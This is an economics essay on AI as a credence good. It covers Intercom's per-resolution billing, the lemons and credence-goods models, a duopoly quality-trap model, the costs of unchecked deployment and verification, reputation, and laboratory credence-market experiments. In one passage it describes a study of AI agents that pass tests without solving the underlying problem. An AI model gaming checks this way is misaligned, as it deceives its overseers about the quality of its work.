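# Market pressure to deploy AI whose quality buyers cannot verify

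## What buyers of AI can and cannot check

Businesses buy AI systems to answer customers, write software, summarise documents and give advice. For much of this work, the buyer cannot tell whether the result was good, sometimes even long after using it. Economists call such products and services credence goods, because buyers must take their quality on trust, and have studied them for half a century in trades like car repair and medicine. When buyers can see the price but not the quality, a seller who cuts both may gain customers without losing any. Whether that pressure leads firms to deploy AI with too little checking depends first on what each buyer can observe.

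An online retailer that hires Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, to answer shoppers' questions knows it will pay $49 a month for a base plan that includes 50 resolved conversations, and $0.99 for each one after that. It can also time the replies and see that they read well, but the invoice doesn't show how many answers were wrong. Under Intercom's published rules, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Twenty-four hours of silence after the last answer is enough to count as leaving. Intercom calls this second case an "assumed resolution". It says it charges for a customer who gives up in frustration and leaves, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

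A thousand resolved conversations in a month therefore cost $989.50 whether ten of the answers were wrong or two hundred, provided the people who got the wrong ones believed them or went away. Intercom does deduct the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the company's forum, a user of the agent called bosbeest asked for a better rule, pointing out that staff would rarely write to a customer in the same chat except to solve a problem the agent had left unsolved. Intercom replied that it had misspoken at a launch event and that a follow-up from staff does not cancel the charge. The rule is public, so Intercom is not deceiving buyers, but a customer's silence is poor evidence that the answer was correct.

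### Search, experience and credence qualities

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, repeats the standard examples of clothes and wine. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying, so a coat is a search good. Wine is an experience good because the buyer has to drink it to know whether it is good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Its typical example was a repair.

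One purchase can combine qualities that buyers can check beforehand, qualities they discover through use, and qualities they may never be able to check. The retailer can see the AI agent's price before signing and learns within a week whether its tone irritates people, but may never learn whether its answers are right. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that buyers of AI can usually observe price, interface and speed, but often cannot observe reliability or the later cost of an error, even after use.

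In 1970, George Akerlof described what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad, or "lemons". A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell it for $8,000. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell it for $3,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000, so the owners of good cars will not sell. Once buyers realize that only lemons are for sale, they will pay at most $4,000, even though many would pay $9,000 for a car they knew was good.

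The buyer of a lemon discovers the defect when the car breaks down. The buyer then warns friends, and honest dealers slowly earn a reputation that lets them charge more. Credence qualities weaken this correction because a customer who received poor quality does not know it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemons problem to AI and adds that providers have an incentive to publish favourable facts about their systems and withhold the rest, so voluntary disclosure only partly solves the problem.

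### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a car repair to distinguish three ways a seller can exploit a buyer's ignorance. A car has broken down, and the driver does not know whether it needs a small adjustment to the motor or a new engine. In undertreatment, the car needs a new engine but the mechanic only makes the adjustment. In overtreatment, the car needs only the adjustment but the mechanic installs a new engine; the car runs, and the driver notices no difference. In overcharging, the mechanic makes the adjustment the car needed but bills for a new engine.

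How a dishonest mechanic cheats depends on what the driver can observe and enforce. If the driver pays only when the car runs afterwards, a simple form of liability, the mechanic earns nothing from undertreatment. When the car needs only an adjustment, the most profitable fraud is to make the adjustment and charge for a new engine, since installing one costs money. If the driver asks for the replaced part to be put in the trunk, the service becomes verifiable, meaning that the driver can see what the mechanic did but not whether it was the right repair. The mechanic can then no longer bill for an engine that wasn't installed, but can still profit from installing an unnecessary one if engines carry the better margin.

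All three can happen with AI services. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a provider can answer some fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one, a substitution that no single response reveals. The buyer overpays, and is also undertreated if the cheaper model's answer was not good enough. Possibly neither side knows whether it was. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of 24 endpoints from three resellers of well-known models. Some endpoints were sold under one model's name while their output carried the fingerprint of another. The resellers had no documented route to the model's maker, so the result does not transfer to the large vendors. It is consistent with a concern in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which points to a growing number of small providers with less reputation to lose. A vendor that bills by usage could also overtreat buyers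 by sending every question about opening hours through its most expensive model.

Unlike a mechanic, who knows which car's repair was skipped, an AI vendor seldom knows which answers were wrong. At best, it knows an error rate from its own tests. Undertreatment in AI therefore comes mostly from a single decision, made for all customers, about how much to spend on the model, testing and human review. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

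### Vendor, deployer and end customer

The car owner deals with one seller, but an AI service usually passes through at least two sales. A vendor such as Intercom sells the agent to a deployer, here the retailer, which then offers it to the end customer. Often there is an earlier sale too, because many vendors buy the model their agent runs on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

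At the first of these links, the deployer has little information about safety. The index covers 30 agents, 13 of them enterprise products that a retailer might buy. It has 240 entries on safety for these agents, and 135 of them record that no public information was found. Only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The index is based on documents and correspondence with the companies, not on tests. A large corporate buyer can demand documents that the public never sees, while a small one has only the company's website.

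The end customer sees even less. Most of the indexed agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a shopper may not know what kind of mistake to look for. But the end customer also has some information that no one else has. If the agent promises delivery on Tuesday and the parcel arrives on Friday, the shopper knows by Tuesday evening that the answer was wrong, while the retailer's records still show a resolved conversation.

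Problems also arise when the firm that chose the AI can see its errors but does not pay for them. Say the retailer's staff read some transcripts and find that the agent tells one shopper in fifty that sale items cannot be returned, when they can. Shoppers who believe it keep the goods, and the retailer keeps the money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that make the business pay. But somebody has to notice the error and complain first.

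A review can be worth its cost overall and still lose the retailer money. Suppose the agent also gives wrong advice about which charger fits which device. A proper review would cost $10,000 and would save the retailer $4,000 in repeat contacts and lost sales, and its customers $15,000 in ruined equipment. The total savings exceed the cost by $9,000, but the retailer would lose $6,000 by paying for the review. AI is inadequately checked when it is deployed with less testing or review than would be worth the cost, counting everyone's losses from errors. If the review cost $30,000, it would cost more than the losses it prevented, and the same unreviewed agent would not be inadequately checked.

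### Which work is cheap to check

Some tasks are much easier to check than others. Arithmetic is very easy because a second program can redo it. Code that comes with a good set of tests is nearly as easy, because the buyer can run the tests and a faulty program will fail within minutes. But Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only in edge cases, and a buyer whose tests miss those cases has to take the program's quality on trust.

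Summaries are harder to check. If an AI summarises a ninety-page contract, the buyer can catch an invented clause by searching the contract for it, but someone has to read the contract to find what the summary left out, which is the work the buyer was paying to avoid. Advice is harder still to check, because its results arrive late and are mixed with the effects of everything else that happened. A bad pension plan, for example, may look fine for twenty years.

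Even when each answer is easy to check, buyers can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000. A manager who reads 100 random transcripts and recognises every error on sight has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 100). For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the manager must read about 3,000 transcripts, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 people a month get a harmful answer in the meantime.

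Whether AI's quality can be checked depends as much on the buyer as on the task. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The obvious explanation is that surgeons find it harder to sell an unnecessary operation to someone who can judge the diagnosis, though doctors may be healthier than other people. Similarly, a property lawyer may quickly spot a bad summary of a lease that a tenant would miss. So it makes little sense to call AI in general a credence good. The same model is close to a search good for a programmer with a test suite and a credence good for a patient with a rash.

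### Whether people learn by using it

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people learn the quality of AI advice with practice. They recruited 1,263 people online. Each person saw an image of between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed, and guessed the number. An algorithm then offered its own estimate, and the person could revise the guess. More accurate guesses earned more money. Each person played 16 rounds, with a new image each time. The algorithm was biased by design. It counted dots in three patches near the edges, where they were sparse, and scaled up, so its estimate was always too low.

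In the basic version, participants never learned the true number. They could compare the advice with their own first guess in each round, and some said afterwards that the advice seemed low. But on average, their revised guesses moved towards the algorithm's advice in all 16 rounds.

The researchers also tried two remedies, feedback and explanation. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised version of the study, reports the results on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means a guess wrong by a factor of two. The average error in the basic version was 0.90. Telling people the true number after each round cut it to 0.48. Explaining how the algorithm worked made people trust it less and raised the error to 1.26. Some very low guesses caused part of that rise, and the researchers conclude only that explanation did not help. The explanation showed where the algorithm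 counted its dots but left people to work out the bias for themselves. The researchers suggest that people who did so still had no better estimate to replace the algorithm's.

How much this shows about credence goods is debatable, and the researchers have retreated somewhat. The 2025 version moves the credence-good interpretation to an appendix and warns that such results depend heavily on the task. It also reports that in the basic version of the experiment, the biased algorithm beat the participants' average first guess in 14 of 16 rounds, so relying on it was not a failure of judgement. A further group of 302 people, who were given both the explanation and the true answers, relied on the algorithm more in the rounds where its advice was good. The study still supports a narrower conclusion, that people did not detect a large and constant bias just by using the algorithm, and that what helped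 was seeing the true answer.

People may misjudge what advice is worth even when they later learn the correct answer. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) had participants forecast share prices 30 days ahead and offered to sell them forecasts from an algorithm, professional analysts or students. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the worst of the three in the first experiment. In a second experiment, participants kept overpaying despite detailed, repeated feedback on the advice and on what they had gained or lost by buying it. Share prices are close to unpredictable, which makes it hard to learn from feedback how good the advice is. Still, the retailer with the AI agent is in a worse position than these participants, because nobody sends it the correct answer after each chat.

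### Outsourcing as a comparison

Companies have already bought work they could not watch through business-process outsourcing (BPO), in which a company pays another firm to run a routine function such as customer service, payroll or claims handling, often in a country with lower wages. A bank that closed its own call centre and hired one abroad could see the price per call and how long callers waited, but it could not walk the floor and listen. As with AI, there was a supplier, a client and a caller who suffered if the answer was bad, and the attraction was usually a lower price. What happened to quality, and how clients monitored it, is therefore some guide to what deployers of AI may face.

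Hiring people is an imperfect guide to buying AI. A call-centre worker who misunderstands the refund policy misleads only their own callers, while a fault in an AI model can recur in every similar conversation, at every company that uses the model. But a deployer can ask the model the same question a thousand times before using it, which an employer can't do with a job applicant.

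## How price competition can push out quality that buyers cannot see

### One firm's choice

A retailer can pay someone to check its AI agent's answers before they reach customers. Suppose checking costs $0.50 per contact, 4 per cent of the answers are wrong, each wrong answer causes a $50 loss, and checking catches every error. The expected loss from an unchecked contact is 4 per cent of $50, or $2.00, so checking leaves society $1.50 better off per contact.

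As with the charger advice, the retailer's decision depends on its share of the loss. If its customers bear 90 per cent, errors cost the retailer $0.20 per contact, so it would lose $0.30 per contact by paying for the check. With 100,000 contacts a month, the retailer is $30,000 a month better off not checking, while its customers lose $180,000. The retailer gains from checking only if it bears more than 25 per cent of the loss.

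Less favourable assumptions raise the threshold. If the check catches only four in five errors, it prevents $1.60 of loss, and the retailer must bear more than 31 per cent of the loss. Correcting the errors it finds also costs money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in a model of one worker deciding how much to hand to AI and how closely to check it. If a person redoes each wrong answer for $5, this adds $0.20 per contact and raises the threshold for a perfect check to 35 per cent.

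A more accurate agent also raises the share of the loss that the retailer must bear before checking pays. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the expected loss is $1.00, so the retailer must bear at least half of it for a $0.50 check to pay. As AI improves, firms may therefore stop checking while it would still save more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted. Below an error rate of 1 per cent, the check costs more than the errors do.

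A monopolist that bore 10 per cent of the loss would also skip the check. Competition matters when a retailer wants to check anyway, out of caution or conscience. Its costs are then $0.30 per contact higher than those of a rival that bears the same share of the loss from its errors but doesn't check. A retailer with comfortable margins can absorb the difference, but one with thin margins has to charge more and will keep its customers only if enough of them can see what the higher price buys.

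### Two vendors, and buyers who cannot all judge

Zhang and colleagues study this situation in a market with two vendors. Each vendor first chooses whether to offer low-quality or high-quality AI, then sets its price. High-quality AI makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each buyer who uses it. It costs the vendor c more per buyer to supply, plus a fixed sum F to develop. It is also slower or less convenient, which buyers count as a loss of ℓ.

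All buyers notice the delay, but only a fraction λ can recognise the better reliability before they buy. On average, buyers therefore value the high-quality product at λv − ℓ more than the other, although its true advantage is v − ℓ.

Buyers also have reasons to prefer one vendor that are unrelated to quality, such as staff who already know its software. Zhang and colleagues represent this by spreading buyers evenly along a line with a vendor at each end. A buyer at one end incurs a cost t by using the vendor at the other. When t is small, buyers switch easily and the vendors compete hard on price.

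If both vendors offer low quality, each takes half the market and earns t/2. If one of them offers high quality and spends nothing on certification, it earns

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)²/18t − F

which is its profit margin per buyer multiplied by its market share, less the fixed cost. Take t = 1, v = 2, c = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.3. Better quality is then worth 2 to each buyer and costs 0.8, counting both the vendor's expense and the buyer's delay. Two low-quality vendors earn 0.5 each. The table gives the outcome when one of them upgrades.

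| Buyers who recognise quality (λ) | High-quality price | Low-quality price | High-quality market share | High-quality profit before F | Low-quality profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.20 | 40% | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 25% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 1.70 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.720 | 0.320 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.980 | 0.180 |

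Even if the upgrade has no fixed cost, it pays only when λv exceeds c + ℓ. With these numbers, the added quality is worth two and a half times what it costs, so the upgrade pays only if more than 40 per cent of buyers can recognise that quality. If only 25 per cent can, upgrading cuts a vendor's profit from 0.5 to 0.405.

High quality would not last in that market even if both vendors started with it. Each would earn 0.5 before fixed costs, but a vendor that switched to low quality could cut its price from 1.50 to 1.10, win 55 per cent of buyers and earn 0.605. Its rival would then do best to switch too.

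### The quality trap and three ways out

When upgrading has a fixed cost, the market can fail even if most buyers can judge quality. At λ = 70 per cent, upgrading raises a vendor's profit from 0.5 to 0.72 before the fixed cost, so the vendor will spend at most 0.22 on development. Society would gain 0.71 before that cost. The upgraded vendor serves 60 per cent of buyers, each of whom brings a net benefit of 1.2, for a total of 0.72, but 0.01 is lost because some of them have moved to a vendor that otherwise suits them less. If the fixed cost is between 0.22 and 0.71, both vendors stay with low quality even though one upgrade would leave society better off.

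Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. The vendor can charge only for the reliability that buyers perceive, though everyone who uses the product is affected by its actual reliability. A buyer who can't tell the two products apart won't pay extra for the better one, even though it would make fewer errors.

Suppose the fixed cost is 0.4, which puts this market in the trap. Certification could get it out by raising λ, but an upgrade would be profitable only if about 91 per cent of buyers could recognise quality. Zhang and colleagues assume that certificates are truthful, but even a truthful report has little effect on what buyers will pay if most of them cannot interpret it, and it costs money to produce.

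A minimum standard bans the low-quality product, so it doesn't matter what buyers understand. Both vendors must pay the fixed cost, and society gains 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. But at a fixed cost above 0.5 the vendors would lose money and might leave, and above 0.6 the ban would do more harm than good. A ban also applies to every use, so a firm that wants ideas for slogans would have to pay for the reliability that a law firm needs.

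Liability makes it more expensive to sell a low-quality product. If low-quality vendors had to pay 0.43 per buyer for errors the better product would have prevented, upgrading would be profitable at the original 70 per cent. With no fixed cost, a charge above 0.8 would be enough even if no buyer could judge quality. Someone must still trace each loss to the vendor, which is hard for the same reason that buyers cannot judge the work. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too much liability can discourage useful products and keep new firms out.

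The model assumes rather naive uninformed buyers, who place no value on reliability they cannot recognise and infer nothing from price. A more cautious buyer might take a very low price as a warning. The 40 per cent threshold also depends on numbers chosen for the model, and nobody has measured λ for a real AI market.

A more important limit is that the model gives no reason to think fiercer price competition makes quality worse, although it explains why competition may fail to remove low quality. The threshold of (c + ℓ)/v does not depend on t, so making it easier for buyers to switch does not raise it. A monopolist serving the same buyers would face the same threshold, because it could charge them only λv − ℓ more for a product that cost c more to supply. At λ = 70 per cent, halving t even raises the reward for upgrading slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24.

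### When AI work is cheap and checking is not

Zhang and colleagues keep the cost of quality constant. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens when the cost of AI work falls much faster than the cost of checking it. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it (c_A) with the wage of a person who would otherwise do it (w), and the cost of human verification (c_H) with the most a firm will pay for it, the verification budget (B).

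A firm automates a task when the AI's cost (c_A) is below a person's (w), and it checks the AI's work when the cost of checking (c_H) is below what it will pay for checking (B). When c_A < w but c_H ≥ B, the firm deploys the AI unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Suppose the retailer's agent handles a contact for $0.40 and a person would cost $4.00. Checking still costs $0.50 and the expected loss is still $2.00. If the retailer bears 10 per cent of the loss, B, the most it will pay for checking, is $0.20, so it does not check the agent. If it had to bear 40 per cent, B would be $0.80 and it would check. Catalini and colleagues likewise treat liability as a way of raising B.

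Unchecked AI can be better than no AI. The total cost to customers and the retailer is $2.40 for an unchecked contact, $0.90 for a checked one, and $4.00 for one handled by a person, assuming the person makes no mistakes. If each error cost $100, an unchecked contact would cost $4.40 in total, and the person would be a better choice than unchecked AI. The retailer would still keep the unchecked agent, because its own cost per contact would be only $0.80.

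Some AI in the zone doesn't need more checking. For example, it isn't worth spending $0.50 to check a birthday greeting if a mistake would cost a few cents.

Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow as computing power and data push c_A down. They model c_H as the checker's wage times the time it takes for the truth about a result to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. Experienced checkers work faster but charge more. A checker who is twice as fast as another but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. Automation may also make experts scarcer by removing the junior work that used to train them.

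Their examples of hidden risk include the 2010 "Flash Crash" in American share prices and the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, which bought homes at prices set with an algorithm. Both involved automated systems that failed when conditions changed, but neither shows that firms skipped checks because others would bear the loss. Zillow itself owned the overpriced homes, and a firm can check too little simply because it misjudges the risk.

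### Whether checking must take human time

The forecast depends on the assumption that human time limits checking, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count only the checks that nobody has yet turned into a measurable test, and they reclassify a check as execution once a program can do it. Human time will therefore always limit the checking that remains, but it is an open question how much remains and whether that amount shrinks.

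*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supports the assumption by arguing that meaningful checking requires a person to inspect at least some fraction of the output, so checking time grows in proportion to the work. People can inspect less as they come to trust the AI, but learning how far to trust it also takes experience in proportion to the work. Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), authors can now generate papers much faster than referees can review them, and "verification has become the expensive step".

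But a firm that only wants to know how often its agent is wrong can review a random sample of fixed size instead of a fixed fraction of the output. To estimate an error rate of about 4 per cent to within one percentage point, it needs to review roughly 1,500 contacts, whether the agent handles 100,000 a month or 10 million. At three minutes each, that takes 75 hours. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the review costs about two cents per contact handled at the lower volume, and far less at the higher one.

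Reviewing a sample of an agent's answers can show whether the agent is good enough to use, but only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong answer. Sampling can miss rare and serious failures, it doesn't stop individual errors from reaching customers, and the firm has to repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would be cheap but call it an illusion, because a model tends to miss the same errors as a similar model whose work it checks. Their equations include a large penalty for these shared errors, which they assume rather than estimate.

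Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both points in *VeriHarness*. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempt office tasks ten times, producing memos, spreadsheets and other files. Each model then reviewed its own attempts, searching the source files for evidence where they disagreed and looking for reasons why all ten might be wrong where they agreed. Finally, it chose and revised one attempt. Across five benchmarks, the revised attempt scored on average 6.2 points higher than a single attempt for Gemini and 6.4 points higher for Claude.

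On one benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34 per cent of the time. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer would not have removed those errors. A model that had the source files but not the researchers' checking procedure achieved only about half as much improvement in choosing the best attempt as a model that had both. Each attempt cost roughly $4 to generate, or $40 a task, which is cheap for a consultant's memo but not for answering a customer's question about a refund.

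Machines can already do some of the checking that Catalini and colleagues reserve for people, especially when the evidence is on file. They can do less when the truth depends on something outside the files, such as whether a parcel arrived. The assumption that checking requires human time is therefore too strong as a general law, though it may hold for much advice and customer service.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that more verification always helps. It models AI agents that divert computing power from useful work to something else, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Firms can pay for verification to discourage this. But when all firms verify more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement. Welfare can still rise if firms shift money from buying more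 AI capacity to verification. The firms in the model know what their agents are inclined to do, unlike buyers who cannot see errors, so the result does not remove the quality trap.

### Paying for what can be counted

The way a buyer pays for AI can also push effort away from quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. Tying pay to the measured duties draws effort away from the others. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it has a good, objective measure of part of the work.

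A vendor that earns $0.99 for each resolved conversation has the same incentive. If its engineers spend a week making the agent close 1,000 more conversations a month, revenue rises by $990 a month. If they spend it removing 1,000 wrong answers that customers would have believed, revenue doesn't change, because the vendor was already charging for those conversations. If they make the agent pass doubtful questions to a person, the vendor loses $0.99 each time, so it earns more when the agent guesses.

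When buyers compare vendors by price per resolution, competition strengthens the incentive to guess. A vendor that spends more on accuracy has higher costs and may resolve fewer conversations, so it looks worse on both price and number of resolutions. A flat monthly fee would remove the reward for guessing, but it would also remove the reward for resolving conversations.

The argument applies only when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same effort. A better underlying model may resolve more conversations and also make fewer mistakes, so a buyer who pays for resolutions may also get some accuracy. The conflict is sharper for testing, human review and how readily the agent says it does not know.

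Buyers could pay for accuracy directly, but they would have to measure it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the buyer start with a cheap signal, such as the length of a response, then decide whether to pay for a careful evaluation before settling the vendor's fee. This saves money on checking. But evaluations are imperfect, so a vendor that uses an expensive model might still receive a poor mark, and it will want a higher fee to accept that risk.

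### Why reputation needs a profit to lose

Sellers sometimes supply good quality because they fear losing customers later. A seller that cuts quality saves money at once but loses business when customers find out. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a seller will keep quality up only if the profit it expects from those customers is worth more than the saving. A firm that just covers its costs makes no profit from them, so the threat of losing them gives it no reason to maintain quality.

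The profit a firm needs to make checking worthwhile depends on how quickly customers would find out if it stopped. For example, a firm might spend $0.50 per contact on checking, bear none of the losses from errors, and value money a month from now at 1 per cent less than money today. If all its customers would leave T months after it stopped checking, then checking is worthwhile only if the firm earns a profit of at least $0.50 × (1.01^T − 1) per contact. That is half a cent if customers find out after one month, 13.5 cents if they take two years, and $1.15 if they take ten. If they never find out, no profit is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

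Carl Shapiro showed in 1983 that the higher price a trusted firm can charge does not necessarily make it unusually profitable over its lifetime. A new firm has to sell good products at a loss until buyers learn to trust it, and the later premium makes up for that loss.

The premium can survive competition. In Klein and Leffler's account, buyers know roughly what good quality costs, so they distrust a seller whose price is too low to give it a reason to maintain quality. Competition can destroy the premium when buyers don't treat a low price as a warning, or when a purchasing department must accept the lowest bid. A firm that skips checks can then undercut an honest firm, which must either give up its premium or lose customers. In these cases, unlike in the duopoly, fiercer price competition can itself reduce quality.

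*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies the same idea to firms that buy answers from AI models and resell them. Customers cannot see how carefully each firm chooses to check the answers, but they leave if they receive a false one. If firms put no value on future business, none of them checks, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of the model.

Where future business does matter, the price must include a profit to make checking worthwhile. In the example, a firm can cut its error rate from 20 to about 10 per cent by spending 0.125 per customer on checking in each period, but it needs a further profit of about 0.19, which is more than the checking costs.

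Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that firms check more when a larger share of customers would suffer badly from errors, which suggests they would check more in law and medicine. But they assume that customers notice every false answer. If customers noticed only one in ten, the required profit in the example would rise from 0.19 to about 0.78.

### When competition raises quality

In the same models, competition can improve quality when quality becomes cheaper to provide. If automated checks reduced both c and ℓ to 0.1 in the duopoly, only 10 per cent of buyers would need to recognise the better product. If a new model were more accurate, cheaper and faster, nobody would need to recognise its accuracy, because buyers would choose it for its price and speed.

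Expert buyers can also protect other buyers if the vendor has to give every customer the same service. A bank that tests an agent thoroughly and rejects it for its errors gives the vendor a reason to fix them, which also benefits a small retailer using the same agent. The retailer loses this protection if the vendor can send the bank's questions to a good model and the retailer's to a cheaper, worse one.

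Competition also helps when errors come to light quickly, customers can leave, and a good reputation is profitable. A deployer that bears more of the loss also has more reason to check. If the retailer in the first example bore half of the $2.00 loss, competition would favour checking, because a rival that skipped the $0.50 check would lose $1.00 to errors.

If hidden quality is the problem, prices should be more closely related to qualities buyers can easily see than to those they can't. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow a partial test because many companies compete to sell access to the same model. Buyers notice a host's speed within seconds, but they have to run tests to learn its accuracy. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but that a buyer could not choose a good host by price. Two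 hosts that advertised the same degree of compression for a model could differ sharply in accuracy.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) fits the prediction less well because it found that hosts running popular models at different speeds charged similar prices. Buyers can easily measure speed, so hidden quality cannot be the only reason prices do not track performance. Both studies compare hosts, but neither tests whether competition lowered quality over time.

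We should also expect companies to check AI more carefully where they pay for its errors themselves, as in their own purchasing, than where their customers pay. When vendors start charging for each case their AI resolves, resolution rates should rise faster than accuracy as judged by independent reviewers. If checking becomes much cheaper and firms still don't do it, its price was probably not the main obstacle.

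The prediction about price competition is the hardest to test. If the duopoly model is right, making it easier for buyers to switch should change quality little, as long as the same share of buyers can judge quality. If firms check their AI to protect their reputations, they should check less as their profits shrink, especially where customers are slow to discover errors. If a firm with large profits would bear the cost of its own errors and still doesn't check its AI, haste or misjudgement is a better explanation than price pressure.

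## Experiments on markets where buyers cannot judge quality

It is hard to test whether price competition lowers hidden quality in real markets, because researchers, like buyers, usually cannot observe that quality. In a laboratory market, researchers decide what each buyer needs, so they know whenever a seller cheats. They can also let sellers compete in some groups but not others, while keeping everything else the same.

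### The standard laboratory market

Many later experiments copy one published in 2011 by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter. In it, 936 students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each round, every buyer had a problem equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 points and solved only a small problem. A buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

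Each seller first posts a price for each treatment. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to buy, without knowing whether the problem is big or small. The seller then learns which it is, chooses a treatment and sends a bill. In the basic version, the seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

A seller who cares only about money will do that every time. A buyer who expects this knows that the treatment will work only half the time, which makes it worth 5 points on average. To do better than staying out, the buyer must pay no more than 3.4 points. Prices are whole numbers, so competing sellers should charge 3. The buyer then gains 2 points on average and the seller gains 1, for a total of 3. If sellers always gave the right treatment, it would cost them 4 points on average and the total gain would be 6. So in theory, hidden quality destroys half of the gain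 from trade.

In theory, the outcome is even worse when each buyer meets only one seller, because nobody would trade. Sellers in the 2011 experiment received 1.6 points in any round without a customer, so a single sale at 3 points, for a profit of 1, was not worth making.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

The researchers tested two rules that should each fix the market in theory. Under liability, the seller has to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the seller has to bill for the treatment actually provided. With verifiability, a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 point either way and has no reason to give the wrong one, so buyers should prefer sellers with prices like these.

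Only liability improved the market's results. When each buyer met one seller and neither liability nor verifiability applied, 45 per cent of buyers bought, and sellers provided too little treatment for 53 per cent of the big problems they saw. The market achieved 18 per cent of the possible gain from trade. With liability this rose to 84 per cent, while with verifiability it was 16 per cent.

Under verifiability, sellers rarely posted prices that gave them the same profit from both treatments. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which earn the seller 4 points for the cheap treatment and only 2 for the expensive one. When sellers did post equal-profit prices, they often overtreated. The researchers think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points from either treatment, but a buyer with a small problem earns 6 from the cheap treatment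 and 2 from the expensive one. Envious sellers can therefore overtreat to bring the buyer's earnings down to their own without reducing their own profit.

Other sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no rule, 27 per cent of them gave the right treatment in every round. But buyers in that market earned an average of only 1 point a round, less than if they had stayed out.

The liability in this experiment was stronger than any law because the software prevented sellers from undertreating, so nobody had to prove anything or go to court.

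### What competition changed

To add competition, the researchers let each buyer see all four sellers' prices and choose among them, instead of pairing each buyer with one seller at random. The table gives each result first without competition and then with it. All the results come from markets where buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

| Rule | Average price paid | Buyers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Share of possible gain |
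|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 → 5.35 | 45% → 73% | 53% → 73% | 18% → 13% |
| Verifiability | 6.44 → 5.19 | 50% → 88% | 60% → 53% | 16% → 34% |
| Liability | 7.77 → 5.42 | 82% → 99% | Not possible | 84% → 92% |
| Both | 7.46 → 5.44 | 82% → 98% | Not possible | 81% → 88% |

Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, both under every rule and with no rule. With no rule, it did not raise efficiency, because sellers gave so many of those buyers the wrong treatment. With verifiability, competition doubled the share of the possible gain that the market achieved, but only to one-third.

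With no rule, undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent when sellers competed, but the difference is not statistically significant. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that competition neither reduced nor increased cheating overall. Only six groups traded with competition and no rule, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of price pressure on quality.

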